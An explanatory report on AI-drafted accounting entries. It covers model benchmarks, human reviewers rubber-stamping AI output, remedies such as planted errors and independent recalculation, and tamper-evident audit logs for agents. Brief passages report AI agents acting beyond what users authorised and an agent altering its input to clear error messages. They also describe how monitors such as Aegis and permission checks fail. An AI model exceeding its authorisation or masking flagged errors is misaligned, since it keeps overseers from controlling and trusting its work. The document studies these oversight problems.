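Companies that sell accounting software publish more relevant tests, but have a commercial interest in the results. DualEntry tested 19 general-purpose models on 101 accounting workflows, and the best was 77.3% accurate, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. ERP News reports that in a later round, models exceeded 90% on classifying transactions and creating journal entries but did much worse on the month-end close. DualEntry lists only 13 questions in each of the two stronger categories, so each question is worth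 almost eight percentage points. A model that is right 70% of the time would get at least 12 of 13 right, and so exceed 90%, about once in 16 tries.

Digits used a larger test of 2,000 transactions from four businesses. Insightful Accountant's *Digits releases latest edition of their Beyond the AI Hype benchmark* reports that leading general-purpose models now classify transactions more accurately than outsourced accountants. Digits' system was 97.8% accurate, 17 percentage points ahead of the best general-purpose model on a single attempt. In a 2025 Digits test with different transactions, no general-purpose model reached 70%. Even at 97.8%, an AI system would misclassify about 800 of 36,000 entries a year, and the company would still need to know the types and sizes of those entries.

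An entry can also have the right account and amount but cite the wrong documents. In one part of *FinBalance* (2026), a test that uses synthetic documents, models made this error in 52% of the entries with the right account and amount. Automatic posting would make the error harder to notice because no reviewer opens the documents. A company that tests its AI should therefore check the documents as well as the figures.

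Fixed rules may still do some of this work better. In Theodoro and Theodoro's study, one of the cheapest arrangements used an AI model only to transcribe scanned pages and fixed rules to do the checking. It cost less than combining the rules with an agent in 54 of 60 test cases and never cost more. An automatic-posting system could likewise use AI to read the invoice and fixed rules to decide whether to post the entry.

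#### Results from real businesses

*GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper* (Kurkiewicz, 2026) tested an open-weight model on one quarter of a small UK company's books. The model entered 59 transactions in 68 minutes for $2.73, and its net value-added tax (VAT) figure was within 7 pence of the one people had prepared. But people had already found the invoices and written notes on anything the documents didn't explain. A correct VAT total also doesn't prove every cost is in the right account, because an annual subscription can carry the same VAT whether the company expenses it or records it as prepaid.

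Choi and Xie's broader field study uses data from 79 small and mid-sized firms. MIT Sloan reports that accountants who used AI software closed their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and kept 12% more detail in the ledger. This is good evidence that AI can speed up bookkeeping without making the records worse. But accountants still worked with the software's output, so the study didn't test automatic posting.

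According to Stanford GSB, senior accountants tended to step in when the software's confidence dropped. Junior staff were more likely to accept its output at face value, even when the software had marked it as uncertain. A well-chosen threshold for sending exceptions to people does little good if the reviewers approve everything they receive.

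## Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

Some reviewers start rubber-stamping, rarely by conscious decision, as the drafts keep turning out right, the deadline gets closer, and opening another contract feels more like a waste of time. Rubber-stamping means approving an output without an examination that could have led to its rejection. Part of the cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss problems the machine doesn't flag.

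### Four hours for 400 entries

Suppose a reviewer has four hours before the month-end deadline to review 400 AI-drafted entries, or 36 seconds each. If 2% of the drafts are wrong, the batch contains eight errors, and a reviewer who catches half of them approves the other four.

Whether half is realistic depends on how long the errors take to find. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from the mathematical theory of search. If a steady search takes *κ* minutes on average to find an error that is there, the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is:

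1 − *e*<sup>−*V*/*κ*</sup>

The table applies this to two kinds of mistake. It assumes a reviewer needs 52 seconds on average to spot a phone bill in the wrong expense account, and five minutes to discover that a subscription runs into next year, because the reviewer has to find and read the contract.

| Time per entry | Chance of catching the phone bill | Chance of catching the subscription |
|---|---|---|
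| 36 seconds | 50% | 11% |
| 72 seconds | 75% | 21% |
| 3 minutes | 97% | 45% |
| 10 minutes | Almost 100% | 86% |

At 36 seconds for each entry, the reviewer catches half of the simple mistakes but only about one in nine of the errors in prepaid costs, which are more likely to misstate profit. These rates are optimistic because the formula assumes the reviewer is looking in the right place and not just comparing totals.

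### Why a more accurate AI can leave as many errors

Lijo's model suggests that this problem may not shrink as a company's AI improves, because a sensible reviewer checks a better system less.

In the model, *q* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *κ* is the time it takes to find an error, *R* is the time to correct it during review, and *c* is the time to deal with it later. The reviewer chooses how long to check to minimize total time, including later repairs. Checking is worthwhile only if *q* is above a threshold, *q*<sup>†</sup> = *κ* / (*c* − *R*). If an error takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to correct during review and 600 minutes to repair later, the threshold is about 0.85% of drafts.

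Above the threshold, the best checking time is *κ* × ln(*q*/*q*<sup>†</sup>). For an AI that gets 10% of drafts wrong, that is 12.3 minutes per draft. If the supplier cuts the error rate to 2%, it falls to 4.3 minutes. In both cases, the search formula shows that 0.85% of all drafts are wrong and get past the reviewer, so the better AI saves eight minutes per draft but does not make the ledger more accurate.

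That exact result depends on the search formula, and Lijo shows that the share of missed errors changes under other assumptions. More generally, a reviewer who overestimates the AI will work faster and miss more errors. In the example, a reviewer who believes that a very unreliable AI is ten times more accurate than it is saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra errors later leave the company with a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft.

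Lijo tested how a stated error rate affects an AI reviewer checking briefs that another AI had drafted from company filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when it had the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment used a single model and doesn't provide direct evidence about people. But it suggests a risk for companies that use a second AI as a checker, because including a supplier's accuracy claim in the checker's instructions could make it check less.

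### Finance managers checking flawed budgets

The most relevant experiment on people gave managers documents that already contained errors. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, analysed the work of 813 managers in finance and human resources. Finance managers checked budget documents, and human resources managers checked job descriptions. Each manager had 20 minutes to check five documents.

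The researchers scored the managers from 0 to 1 using F1, which combines the share of errors they found with the share of their flags that were right. A manager who finds half of the errors and is right about half of their flags scores 0.5. Managers who believed they were checking an AI tool's output averaged 0.48.

The managers missed many errors whoever they thought had written the drafts, so this poor result isn't evidence of special trust in AI. Other managers received the same documents labeled as the work of a human employee called Alex or an "AI employee" called ALEX-3, and neither label made a statistically significant difference on average. The managers had no contract to consult and no real budget at stake, so their scores may not match their performance at work.

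The label did matter to managers whose own companies list AI agents on their organisational charts. In this group, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool lowered the score by about 0.07 from 0.44, or roughly 16%, and raised requests for another person's review by 22 percentage points from 50%. The group was fairly small. In the survey before the experiment, 23% of managers worked at such companies, and the same share of 813 would be about 190 people, spread over three labels. The result is a reason not to give an accounting agent a name and a job title, but it needs to be replicated.

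#### When two people rely on each other

These managers found fewer errors and were more likely to pass the work on to someone else. This can weaken any process with two checks, because a preparer may look less closely knowing that a reviewer will see the entry later, while the reviewer assumes the preparer has already read the contract.

Suppose the preparer and the reviewer would each catch half of the errors if they knew nobody else was checking. Of the eight errors in the batch, the preparer would miss four and the reviewer would miss two of those. If each relies on the other and catches only 30%, the preparer misses 5.6 on average and the reviewer misses 3.9 of those. That is about the four errors that one careful person would have left working alone, even though two people signed every entry.

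In Wiles and colleagues' experiment, 98% of managers in the comparison group wanted another review when asking was free. Only 45% asked in another version, which paid managers for asking if they had missed more than half of the errors and penalised them for asking if they hadn't. An accounting department that lets people freely send any entry to a colleague should expect a long queue, which will leave the colleague even less time for each entry.

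### What accountants do with uncertain suggestions

*Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) combines a survey of 277 accountants with a field study of 79 firms covering hundreds of thousands of transactions. The software in the study attaches a confidence score to each suggestion, so the researchers could see whether accountants treated low-confidence suggestions differently.

MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that senior accountants were more willing than juniors to step in when confidence was low. But when the software suggests different categories for an uncertain transaction, accountants in general "tend to still follow AI's suggestions," even though a person's judgement should be most useful on these transactions.

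Less experienced accountants may also make the opposite mistake and "under-utilize the AI's suggestions", according to the researchers quoted in CFO Dive. A junior who ignores a good suggestion and picks the wrong account also puts an error in the books, but anyone judging reviewers by a simple count of overrides would think that junior was being careful.

Experienced accountants were more selective about which work they gave the AI. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI*, a blog post that quotes the paper at length, reports that one standard deviation more experience was associated with 6% more use of AI for sorting transactions into categories and 3% less for accruals. That fits the accuracy tests, in which AI did much better at classification than at month-end work.

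Firms in the field data had chosen to use the software, so they may already have been better organised than others. Choi and Xie therefore also ran a pilot experiment that assigned AI help at random. Participants with AI help categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without it. Random assignment makes this better evidence that the AI caused the improvement, though only for one fairly simple task.

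AI help doesn't improve every kind of checking. In Brodeur's comparison of teams that tried to reproduce published research, teams with AI assistance had no measurable advantage over those without it and detected fewer major errors. Finding a flaw in an analysis is arguably more like reviewing an accrual than choosing an account for a phone bill.

### Anchors, effort and fluent explanations

Reviewers who see a proposed answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this on 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. For some teachers the right mark was 8, and for others it was 2. Teachers were told that the suggested mark came from either a colleague or an AI system.

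The right mark was easy to work out, yet many teachers stayed near 5. When the suggested mark was too harsh, the teachers' marks were off by an average of 1.39 points if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 if it was labelled as AI's. The researchers' regression puts the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, although the raw averages differ by only about 14%. When the suggestion was too generous, the label made no significant difference. The teachers' only incentive was a €0.50 donation to charity, so some may not have tried very hard.

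Goulas and colleagues found that teachers accepted harsh marks from an AI partly because they thought it was competent. Accounting reviewers may likewise be less suspicious of an AI that appears strict. For example, recording the whole $120,000 software invoice as an expense looks cautious because it lowers this year's profit. Nobody has tested this on accountants, and a manager with a profit target would have the opposite bias.

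Accepting a suggestion is also less work than changing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. In many accounting systems, approving an entry takes one click. Correcting the software invoice means choosing another account, setting up twelve monthly entries and explaining the change. A company can make such corrections easier at little cost, for example by adding a button that spreads a cost over the contract period.

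The AI's own explanation may not help reviewers catch its errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that a fluent rationale may contain unsupported claims, and that the probability a model assigns to its words isn't the probability that an accounting conclusion is right. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when they made the answer easier to verify. For example, "Recorded as an expense in line with company policy" gives the reviewer nothing to check, but a reviewer could follow a link to the clause that sets the contract's start and end dates and verify them in a few seconds.

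### Long runs of correct answers

A reviewer who has just approved 200 correct drafts has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. Experiments on radiologists suggest that this expectation can form quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

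| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The study was small and used invented suggestions. Its later suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, whereas an AI used in accounting may make one mistake in 50 routine drafts.

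Rarer errors may be harder to catch. Psychologists have found that people searching images, such as luggage scans for weapons, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, partly because they get used to answering "nothing there". If reviewers behave the same way, they will miss a larger share of an AI's errors when its error rate falls from 10% to 1%.

Older research on automation bias separates errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. An accountant makes an error of commission by approving the wrong account for the software invoice, and an error of omission by not noticing that the AI stopped drafting a monthly accrual. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI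 advice made them less accurate than they were without advice. According to the same review, people defer more as the AI's output gets harder to verify.

These findings may overstate the problem for professionals doing their own jobs. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four that didn't find it recruited experts and gave them realistic tasks. An accountant who knows the supplier and will have to explain any mistake is more like those experts, but may not be when there are only 36 seconds for each entry.

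### When auditors trust AI too little

Some professionals have the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, which *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* defines as the tendency to discount a computer's advice more heavily than identical advice from a person. That paper is an early version of *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022), which reports the best-known experiment on this subject in auditing.

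In one experiment, auditors received evidence that contradicted a client's complex estimate. Some were told that the evidence came from their firm's AI system, and others that it came from a human specialist. Those who were told it came from the AI proposed smaller adjustments to the client's figure, especially when the client had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs. Such distrust can leave an overstated asset in the accounts even though the AI has found the problem.

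Later work suggests that some of the resistance comes from auditors' feelings about their own role. Researchers writing for the Illinois CPA Society (2026) concluded that AI can threaten auditors' professional identity. They had instead expected highly experienced auditors to be sceptical of algorithms or of results that nobody could explain. *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) describes a possible remedy from the same line of research, having auditors affirm their own strengths before they consider the advice.

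Managers' familiarity with AI also affects how much they trust its evidence. The Wisconsin School of Business reports an experiment in which financial managers responded to an auditor's proposed value for a patent. Managers whose companies used AI accepted an amount nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation when the evidence came from AI than when it came from a person. For a real patent, that would have changed the value by $1,045,391. Managers at companies with less AI experience trusted AI evidence almost as much as a person's.

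People may make both kinds of mistake because they prefer the choice that causes less work or conflict. Someone reviewing a journal entry can accept the AI's answer by clicking a button, while an auditor in Commerford's experiment who accepts it has to tell a client that its estimate is wrong and defend a larger adjustment. The experiments weren't designed to test this explanation, but it would suggest checking for too much trust in the AI when people approve entries and too little when they challenge management.

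People also misjudge how much a second opinion adds. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated their own information as independent of the AI's. Similarly, a reviewer who agrees with the AI after reading the same badly worded invoice may think two sources have confirmed the answer, but both relied on the invoice, and a second source would be a separate document such as the contract.

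### What a 97% approval rate proves

Accounting software companies publish little about how often customers approve their agents' drafts. The best figures come from Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs software and can ask its user for permission before each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

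A perfect reviewer of a good system would approve almost everything, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping. The table shows the approval rates different reviewers would have if they never rejected a correct draft.

| Drafts that are wrong | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who catches half | Reviewer who checks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 3% | 97% | 98.5% | 100% |
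| 10% | 90% | 95% | 100% |

A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of drafts if 3% were wrong, but so would a reviewer who catches only three errors in ten if 10% were wrong. To tell these cases apart, the company needs an independent estimate of the error rate. Anthropic accepts that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands.

The company therefore ran an experiment with a known error. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% of those after 50 or more requests. A reviewer with 400 journal entries reaches 50 in the first half-hour.

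This is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97% figure, but it has limits. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad approval couldn't hurt them. Some of the fall over time may also have come from a change in who was still being tested, since people who click through requests quickly would be more likely to reach 50. Anthropic published the results to promote an automated check that replaces most of these approvals.

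Claude Code users respond differently to whole plans, rejecting 39% of them. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because rejecting a plan may only mean the user prefers another approach. Still, people seem more willing to push back on a few substantial decisions than on hundreds of small ones. A controller might get more from a reviewer by asking them to approve the month's prepaid costs as a list, with contract dates, than by asking about each entry as it arrives.

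### Remedies and what they cost

#### Recording an answer before seeing the AI's

A reviewer can't anchor on the AI's proposal if the screen hides it until they have chosen an account. This is an example of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* doesn't assume that the effect carries over to professional accounting, and warns that compulsory checking can become a formality or make people more attached to a mistaken first answer.

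The main drawback is the time this takes. If a reviewer needs five minutes to work out an entry, all 400 would take more than 33 hours, which removes most of the benefit of having the AI draft them. Working out only the 20 largest unfamiliar invoices would take an hour and 40 minutes. When the reviewer's answer differs from the AI's, someone should check the contract instead of assuming that either is right.

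#### Planted errors

A company can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by including drafts it knows are wrong, as Anthropic did. The results also give a rough estimate of how many real errors the reviewers miss. Dividing the number of real errors they find by the share of planted errors they catch gives the probable total. If they catch 10 of 20 planted errors and find four real ones, there were probably about eight real errors, of which they missed about four.

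The estimate is imprecise because catching 10 of 20 planted errors is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The number of missed errors could therefore be anywhere from one or two to 11. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. The company could reduce the uncertainty by planting more errors over several months. Planting 20 in a single batch of 400 would more than triple the number of wrong drafts, and reviewers would probably notice.

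Planted test entries must never reach the ledger. Anthropic changed only the text that testers saw, so approving the dangerous command didn't run it. An accounting system would similarly need to block planted entries even if the reviewer approves them, and to keep a record that lets an auditor tell a test from attempted fraud.

#### Smaller queues

If the reviewer sees only 80 of the 400 entries, four hours allows three minutes for each. If an error takes 52 seconds to find on average, the chance of catching one in an entry the reviewer sees rises from 50% to 97%. But the reviewer can't catch errors in the other 320, so the company depends on how well it chose the 80.

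If six of the eight errors are in the smaller queue, the reviewer catches nearly all six, and about two errors reach the ledger, compared with four before. If only two are in the queue, about six reach the ledger. In this example, the smaller queue is better only if it contains more than half of the errors.

Northeastern University's *Learning from Accountants* (2026) describes how PredictAP, an invoice-processing product, uses separate confidence scores for the supplier, property and ledger account to route invoices to reviewers. Separate scores are more useful than a single score because they show the reviewer which field to check. Even well-calibrated scores can be wrong for particular invoices, so a smaller review queue should also include large contracts and a random sample of high-confidence drafts.

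#### Independent recalculation

Software doesn't get tired after 50 entries. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. People blocked only six that it would have allowed, so adding their review would have raised the share blocked to just under 90%. The check does worse on less obvious cases. In Anthropic's earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions by the agent that went beyond what the user had authorised.

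A fixed calculation can work out this year's share of a prepaid cost from the contract dates and price. A person can also quickly check whether a figure makes sense. AB magazine, published by the accounting body ACCA, argues that traditional reviews look for human errors and miss those made by AI. It says an analytical review, which compares a figure with what related information suggests it should be, would have exposed a US$200 billion error at EY.

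A fixed calculation takes little effort to run once someone has built it. But reviewers may treat a green tick as proof that the entry is right, when the calculation checks for only one possible error.

#### Rotating reviewers

Moving reviewers between suppliers or departments brings in someone who hasn't spent months approving the same correct bills. It also makes collusion between a preparer and a reviewer harder. The case for rotation rests mostly on reasoning, since none of the experiments above tested it. One drawback is that a new reviewer may not know that a certain supplier always bills a year in advance.

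The evidence is better for rotating people between reviewing and preparing. In a dissertation experiment, Carrasco (2016) found that junior auditors who had first prepared basic audit work later found more planted mechanical errors than those who had only reviewed. If AI drafts every entry, new accountants may never get that practice. A company could have each of them prepare a few entries by hand every month, including some annual contracts, although this is slower.

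#### Tracking review time and corrections

Review times can show that a reviewer didn't check the work. Someone who approves 60 annual contracts in ten minutes can't have read them. A long review is weaker evidence of careful reading, because the reviewer may have been answering email. A fall in corrections, like a fall in the override rate, could mean that the machine is making fewer errors or that reviewers are catching fewer of them.

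Lijo recommends measuring the time people save together with the errors that remain. To find those errors, someone who doesn't know whether AI helped produce the work audits it after it is finished. An accounting department could use its random samples of posted entries for this audit. Sampling is slow, but it measures the quality of the entries rather than how much effort seems to have gone into them.

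#### How people can game these measures

A company that judges reviewers by a metric gives them a reason to improve the metric instead of their reviews. Managers have similar incentives, particularly if they have promised that AI will save money.

| Measure | How someone could game it | What makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer first | The reviewer enters the account that the AI usually picks | Comparing first answers with an independent solution for a sample |
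| Planted errors | Reviewers warn each other, or a manager plants only obvious mistakes | Having internal audit copy past errors and plant them at random |
| Smaller queues | A manager loosens the routing rules, or counts a group of 50 entries as one item | Sampling entries that skipped the queue |
| Independent recalculation | Someone changes the contract dates until the figures agree | Taking dates from the original contract and logging every change |
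| Rotating reviewers | The usual person does the work under a colleague's name | Individual logins and occasional observation |
| Review time | The reviewer leaves the contract open on a second screen | Asking the reviewer to explain a few recent decisions |
| Number of corrections | The reviewer rewords descriptions or rejects correct drafts | Counting only changes to accounts, amounts or dates, and checking that they were right |

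Planted errors and blind samples are the hardest measures to game, because reviewers don't know which entries are being used to test them. Review time is the easiest to game, because the system can log that a contract stayed open for four minutes but not whether anyone read it.

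## Whether a record can show why an entry was made

Logs of AI systems have a similar gap. A log may show that an agent opened a contract without showing whether anything in the contract affected the entry it drafted. How much an auditor can learn from the log depends on the question:

- What happened? The log answers this directly if the system recorded every step.
- Where did the data come from? This takes links from the entry to particular versions of particular documents.
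- Can anyone reproduce the result? This takes the stored inputs and access to the same model.
- Was the judgement right? A log of the agent's work can't settle this. For the $120,000 software invoice, the answer is in the contract.

An auditor who asks why an agent expensed an invoice may want a cause, such as a missing contract, or a justification, such as an accounting policy. Logs are much more useful for identifying causes than justifications.

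### A full record for the software invoice

Suppose the AI proposes to expense the whole $120,000 and a careful reviewer corrects the draft. With invented details, a full record might look like this:

| Field | What the record holds | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Source document and version | The PDF as received on 1 October, and the extracted supplier, date and total; service period blank | The AI missed the twelve-month period when it read the invoice |
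| Contract terms retrieved | By the AI, none; by the reviewer, version 2 of the contract, 1 October to 30 September | The AI drafted the entry without the contract |
| Instructions | Version 14: "Expense software unless the service period is longer than one month" | What the AI should have done with the dates |
| Model and configuration | Exact model version, settings and confidence threshold | Whether an earlier test covers this system |
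| Tool calls | A contract search with no results; a search that returned five past invoices, all expensed | What the AI looked for and found |
| Proposed entry | Debit software expense $120,000, credit accounts payable $120,000, with the AI's explanation | What the AI proposed before anyone changed it |
| Checks run | Supplier and total matched; prepaid calculation skipped because the dates were blank | Which control failed to run |
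| Edits | Reviewer changed the debit to prepaid software and added monthly entries of $10,000 | The review changed the result |
| Posting reference | Entry number and posting time | Which ledger entry came from this draft |

A complete record would also identify who approved the entry and who answers for it.

The record shows several possible causes. The AI extracted no service period, found no contract and read five past invoices that the company had expensed. But the log can't show which of these mattered, and the model might have expensed the invoice even if it had found the contract.

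Failed attempts belong in the record too. Microsoft's agent, for example, can change its input to clear an error message. If the log keeps only the attempt that worked, an auditor won't know that a control flagged the first one.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes a shorter minimum for the record: changes in the agent's status, its activity, its decisions and escalations, and its interactions with people. The framework is for business agents in general, and the paper illustrates it with an email agent but does not evaluate it. An accounting system also needs to record links to documents and to the ledger.

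Those links help an auditor trace what followed from a mistake as well as what caused it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, gives a hypothetical example in which an agent reads a false headline, stores the belief that a company's outlook is good, and buys its shares twice. If the log shows which stored beliefs each order used, a reviewer can start from the headline, find both purchases and leave an unrelated bond trade alone. None of the designs in the survey keeps such a record.

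An accounting agent that learns from past invoices also needs a log of which entries it retrieved for each draft. If nobody had corrected the October entry, the agent might have copied it when it coded other subscriptions. An auditor could then search the log for every draft for which the agent had retrieved that entry.

### How a tamper-evident log works

A detailed record is of little use if someone can change it without anyone noticing. Suppose a reviewer approves an AI's incorrect draft entry after four seconds. When auditors find the error, the reviewer edits the log to make the review look careful.

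A hash function can expose the edit. It turns any text into a short code, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, a small change gives a completely different one, and finding another text with the same hash is impractical. In a hash chain, the system calculates each record's hash from the record and the hash before it:

*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, *record*<sub>*i*</sub>)

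Here *H* is the hash function and *h*<sub>*i*</sub> is the hash of record *i*. The first record has no predecessor, so the system uses a fixed starting value. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Record | Original content | Stored hash | Content after the edit | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI drafts $120,000 to software expense | 7c1e | Unchanged | 7c1e |
| 2 | Reviewer approves after 4 seconds, contract not opened | 40da | Reviewer approves after 6 minutes, contract opened | b92f |
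| 3 | System posts the entry | e815 | Unchanged | 19a3 |

An auditor who recalculates the hash of record 2 gets b92f instead of the stored 40da. If the reviewer has replaced 40da with b92f, the stored hash of record 3 no longer matches, because the system calculated it from 40da. To hide the edit, the reviewer has to replace every hash from record 2 to the end of the log.

Someone with full control of the file can do that in seconds. The company therefore needs to keep a recent hash where that person can't change it, for example by sending the latest one to its auditor every night. The auditor can also use that copy to detect records deleted from the end of the log. Without it, someone could delete record 3 unnoticed, because the first two would still form a valid chain.

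Even a perfectly protected chain can't show that a record was true or complete when the system wrote it. If the AI misreads the service period as one month, the chain preserves the misreading. If a finance director tells an employee over the phone to treat certain fees as prepaid, and nobody records the call, the chain won't show that it is missing. The company can compare the log with the ledger to find entries missing from the log, but this won't reveal a search or conversation that was never logged.

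### What researchers have built and measured

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a small open-source program that keeps a log of this kind. The program records technical events, such as the release of a new model version, in the same sequence as human decisions, such as approvals and waivers. In one of the paper's scenarios, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank could use the log to establish which model and instructions were in use and who had authorised them. It would still have to work out why the customer got bad advice, because such logs provide traceability "but not causal explanation."

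The program is a proof of concept. Ojewale and colleagues describe the extra computing work as modest but publish no measurements. The basic version doesn't sign its records, so anyone able to rewrite the file could rebuild the chain. They suggest adding signatures or outside timestamps where a company needs more protection.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, point out that this design follows the life of a model, from training to deployment, and leaves out the tool calls and retries that make up an agent's work on a single invoice. They set five conditions for auditing an agent:

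- The log has enough detail to reconstruct each important action.
- It covers the surrounding steps, including retries and approvals.
- An auditor can decide from it whether the agent followed the rules.
- It identifies the people and components responsible.
- Something protects it from undetected changes.

The third condition can fail because of a single missing field. Suppose a company requires reviewers to open the contract for every invoice above $50,000. If its software doesn't log which documents reviewers open, nobody can tell from the log whether they followed the rule, even if the log includes every other event.

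Nian and colleagues rate protection against changes on a scale from 0 to 3. Level 0 has no protection, level 1 lets the system add records but not alter them, level 2 uses a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures that an outsider can verify. They also propose an "Auditability Card" on which developers would answer a question about each condition and explain what happens if logs go missing. A company could ask the supplier of its accounting agent the same six questions.

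The measurements come from three separate projects. A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security problems, 44% of them critical. The scan is weak evidence about record-keeping because it checked for security faults and didn't examine the logs the agents produce.

The second project is more useful to an accounting department. Its program, Aegis, intercepts each tool call, checks it against a set of rules and writes a signed, hash-chained record. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per call, so an agent that makes 30 calls for an invoice would take about a quarter of a second longer. Aegis stopped all 48 test attacks but also raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, if the false alarms were independent, about 30% of invoices with 30 calls each would have at least one. The rules would need tuning before they were practical for an accounting team.

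In the third project, researchers tried to identify which agent was responsible without using logs. They hid statistical signals in the text that four to six cooperating agents wrote, then used the signals to work out which agent had written each part. They attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly in the main tests, but only 22% to 24% in a harder test that removed every agent's identity. The signals must be added as the agents write, and a journal entry of a dozen words is probably too short to hold them. The signals also can't show whether an entry followed company policy.

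Nian and colleagues developed all three tools themselves, examined no commercial products, and haven't yet carried out a complete audit of any one system. Their results are good evidence that strong logging is practical, but they don't establish that an auditor could reach a sound conclusion from the logs.

### Running the model again

An auditor can test a fixed rule by running it again on the same invoice, but a generative model may give a different answer the second time. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word and often picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. If the correct account, "prepaid", has a 95% chance and "expense" has 5%, about one run in 20 will produce the wrong account.

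An auditor who reruns a model to check an entry may get a different answer. Many systems can be set to always pick the most likely word, but small rounding differences in the supplier's computers can still change the choice when two words are almost equally likely. The inputs may also have changed, because an agent that searches past invoices will find more of them in February than it did in October. The supplier may also have updated the model without notice. Ren and colleagues point out that the auditor may be unable to tell which of these caused the difference, so they want the record to include the model version and configuration.

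In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran AI agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times across three financial tasks. Small models repeated themselves almost perfectly but were only 20% to 42% accurate, which shows that a system can be consistently wrong. The most advanced models repeated themselves between 50% and 96% of the time. Newer models may do better, and the tests did not cover journal entries specifically.

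Suppose the company stored the exact inputs, and the model expenses the software invoice in 19 of 20 new runs. This is good evidence that the model tends to make this mistake with these inputs, so the auditor should look at similar invoices. It is not evidence that expensing the cost was right. If the model never expenses the invoice in 20 new runs, the log may still be accurate, because a model that makes the mistake once in 20 runs on average has a 36% chance of completing 20 runs without making it.

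Auditors can learn more about causes by changing one input at a time. Suppose the model expenses the invoice in 48 of 50 runs with the stored inputs, but in only 5 of 50 when the auditor adds the contract. The missing contract then probably explains most of the problem. If removing the company's five past invoices makes a bigger difference, they are the likelier cause. These tests measure what the model tends to do, so they can't prove what happened in the original run.

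All of this requires access to the model, and suppliers retire old models, sometimes before auditors have finished reviewing the entries those models drafted. Running the replacement shows only how the replacement behaves. The auditor can still read the original draft and work out the right entry from the contract, but can no longer measure how often the old model made the mistake. A company that learns of the retirement date in time can rerun its test entries and largest live entries on the old model and keep the results. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its files, the company could also store the model and the software needed to run it.

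### Keeping records apart from AI-written findings

Ren and colleagues rank evidence about an AI agent much as an auditor would, with the agent's own account at the bottom. The table lists their levels from weakest to strongest and applies them to the software invoice.

| Level | Example for the software invoice |
|---|---|
| Management representation | The AI's explanation and its confidence score |
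| Internal records | The log of a contract search that found nothing |
| Re-performance and stress testing | New runs of the model with and without the contract |
| Model inspection | A study of the model's internal workings, which customers of a hosted model usually can't do |
| External confirmation | The supplier's written confirmation that the subscription lasts twelve months |

The first level is named after the statements that a company's managers make to their auditors. An AI's explanation can be useful in the same way, but an auditor needs other evidence to support it.

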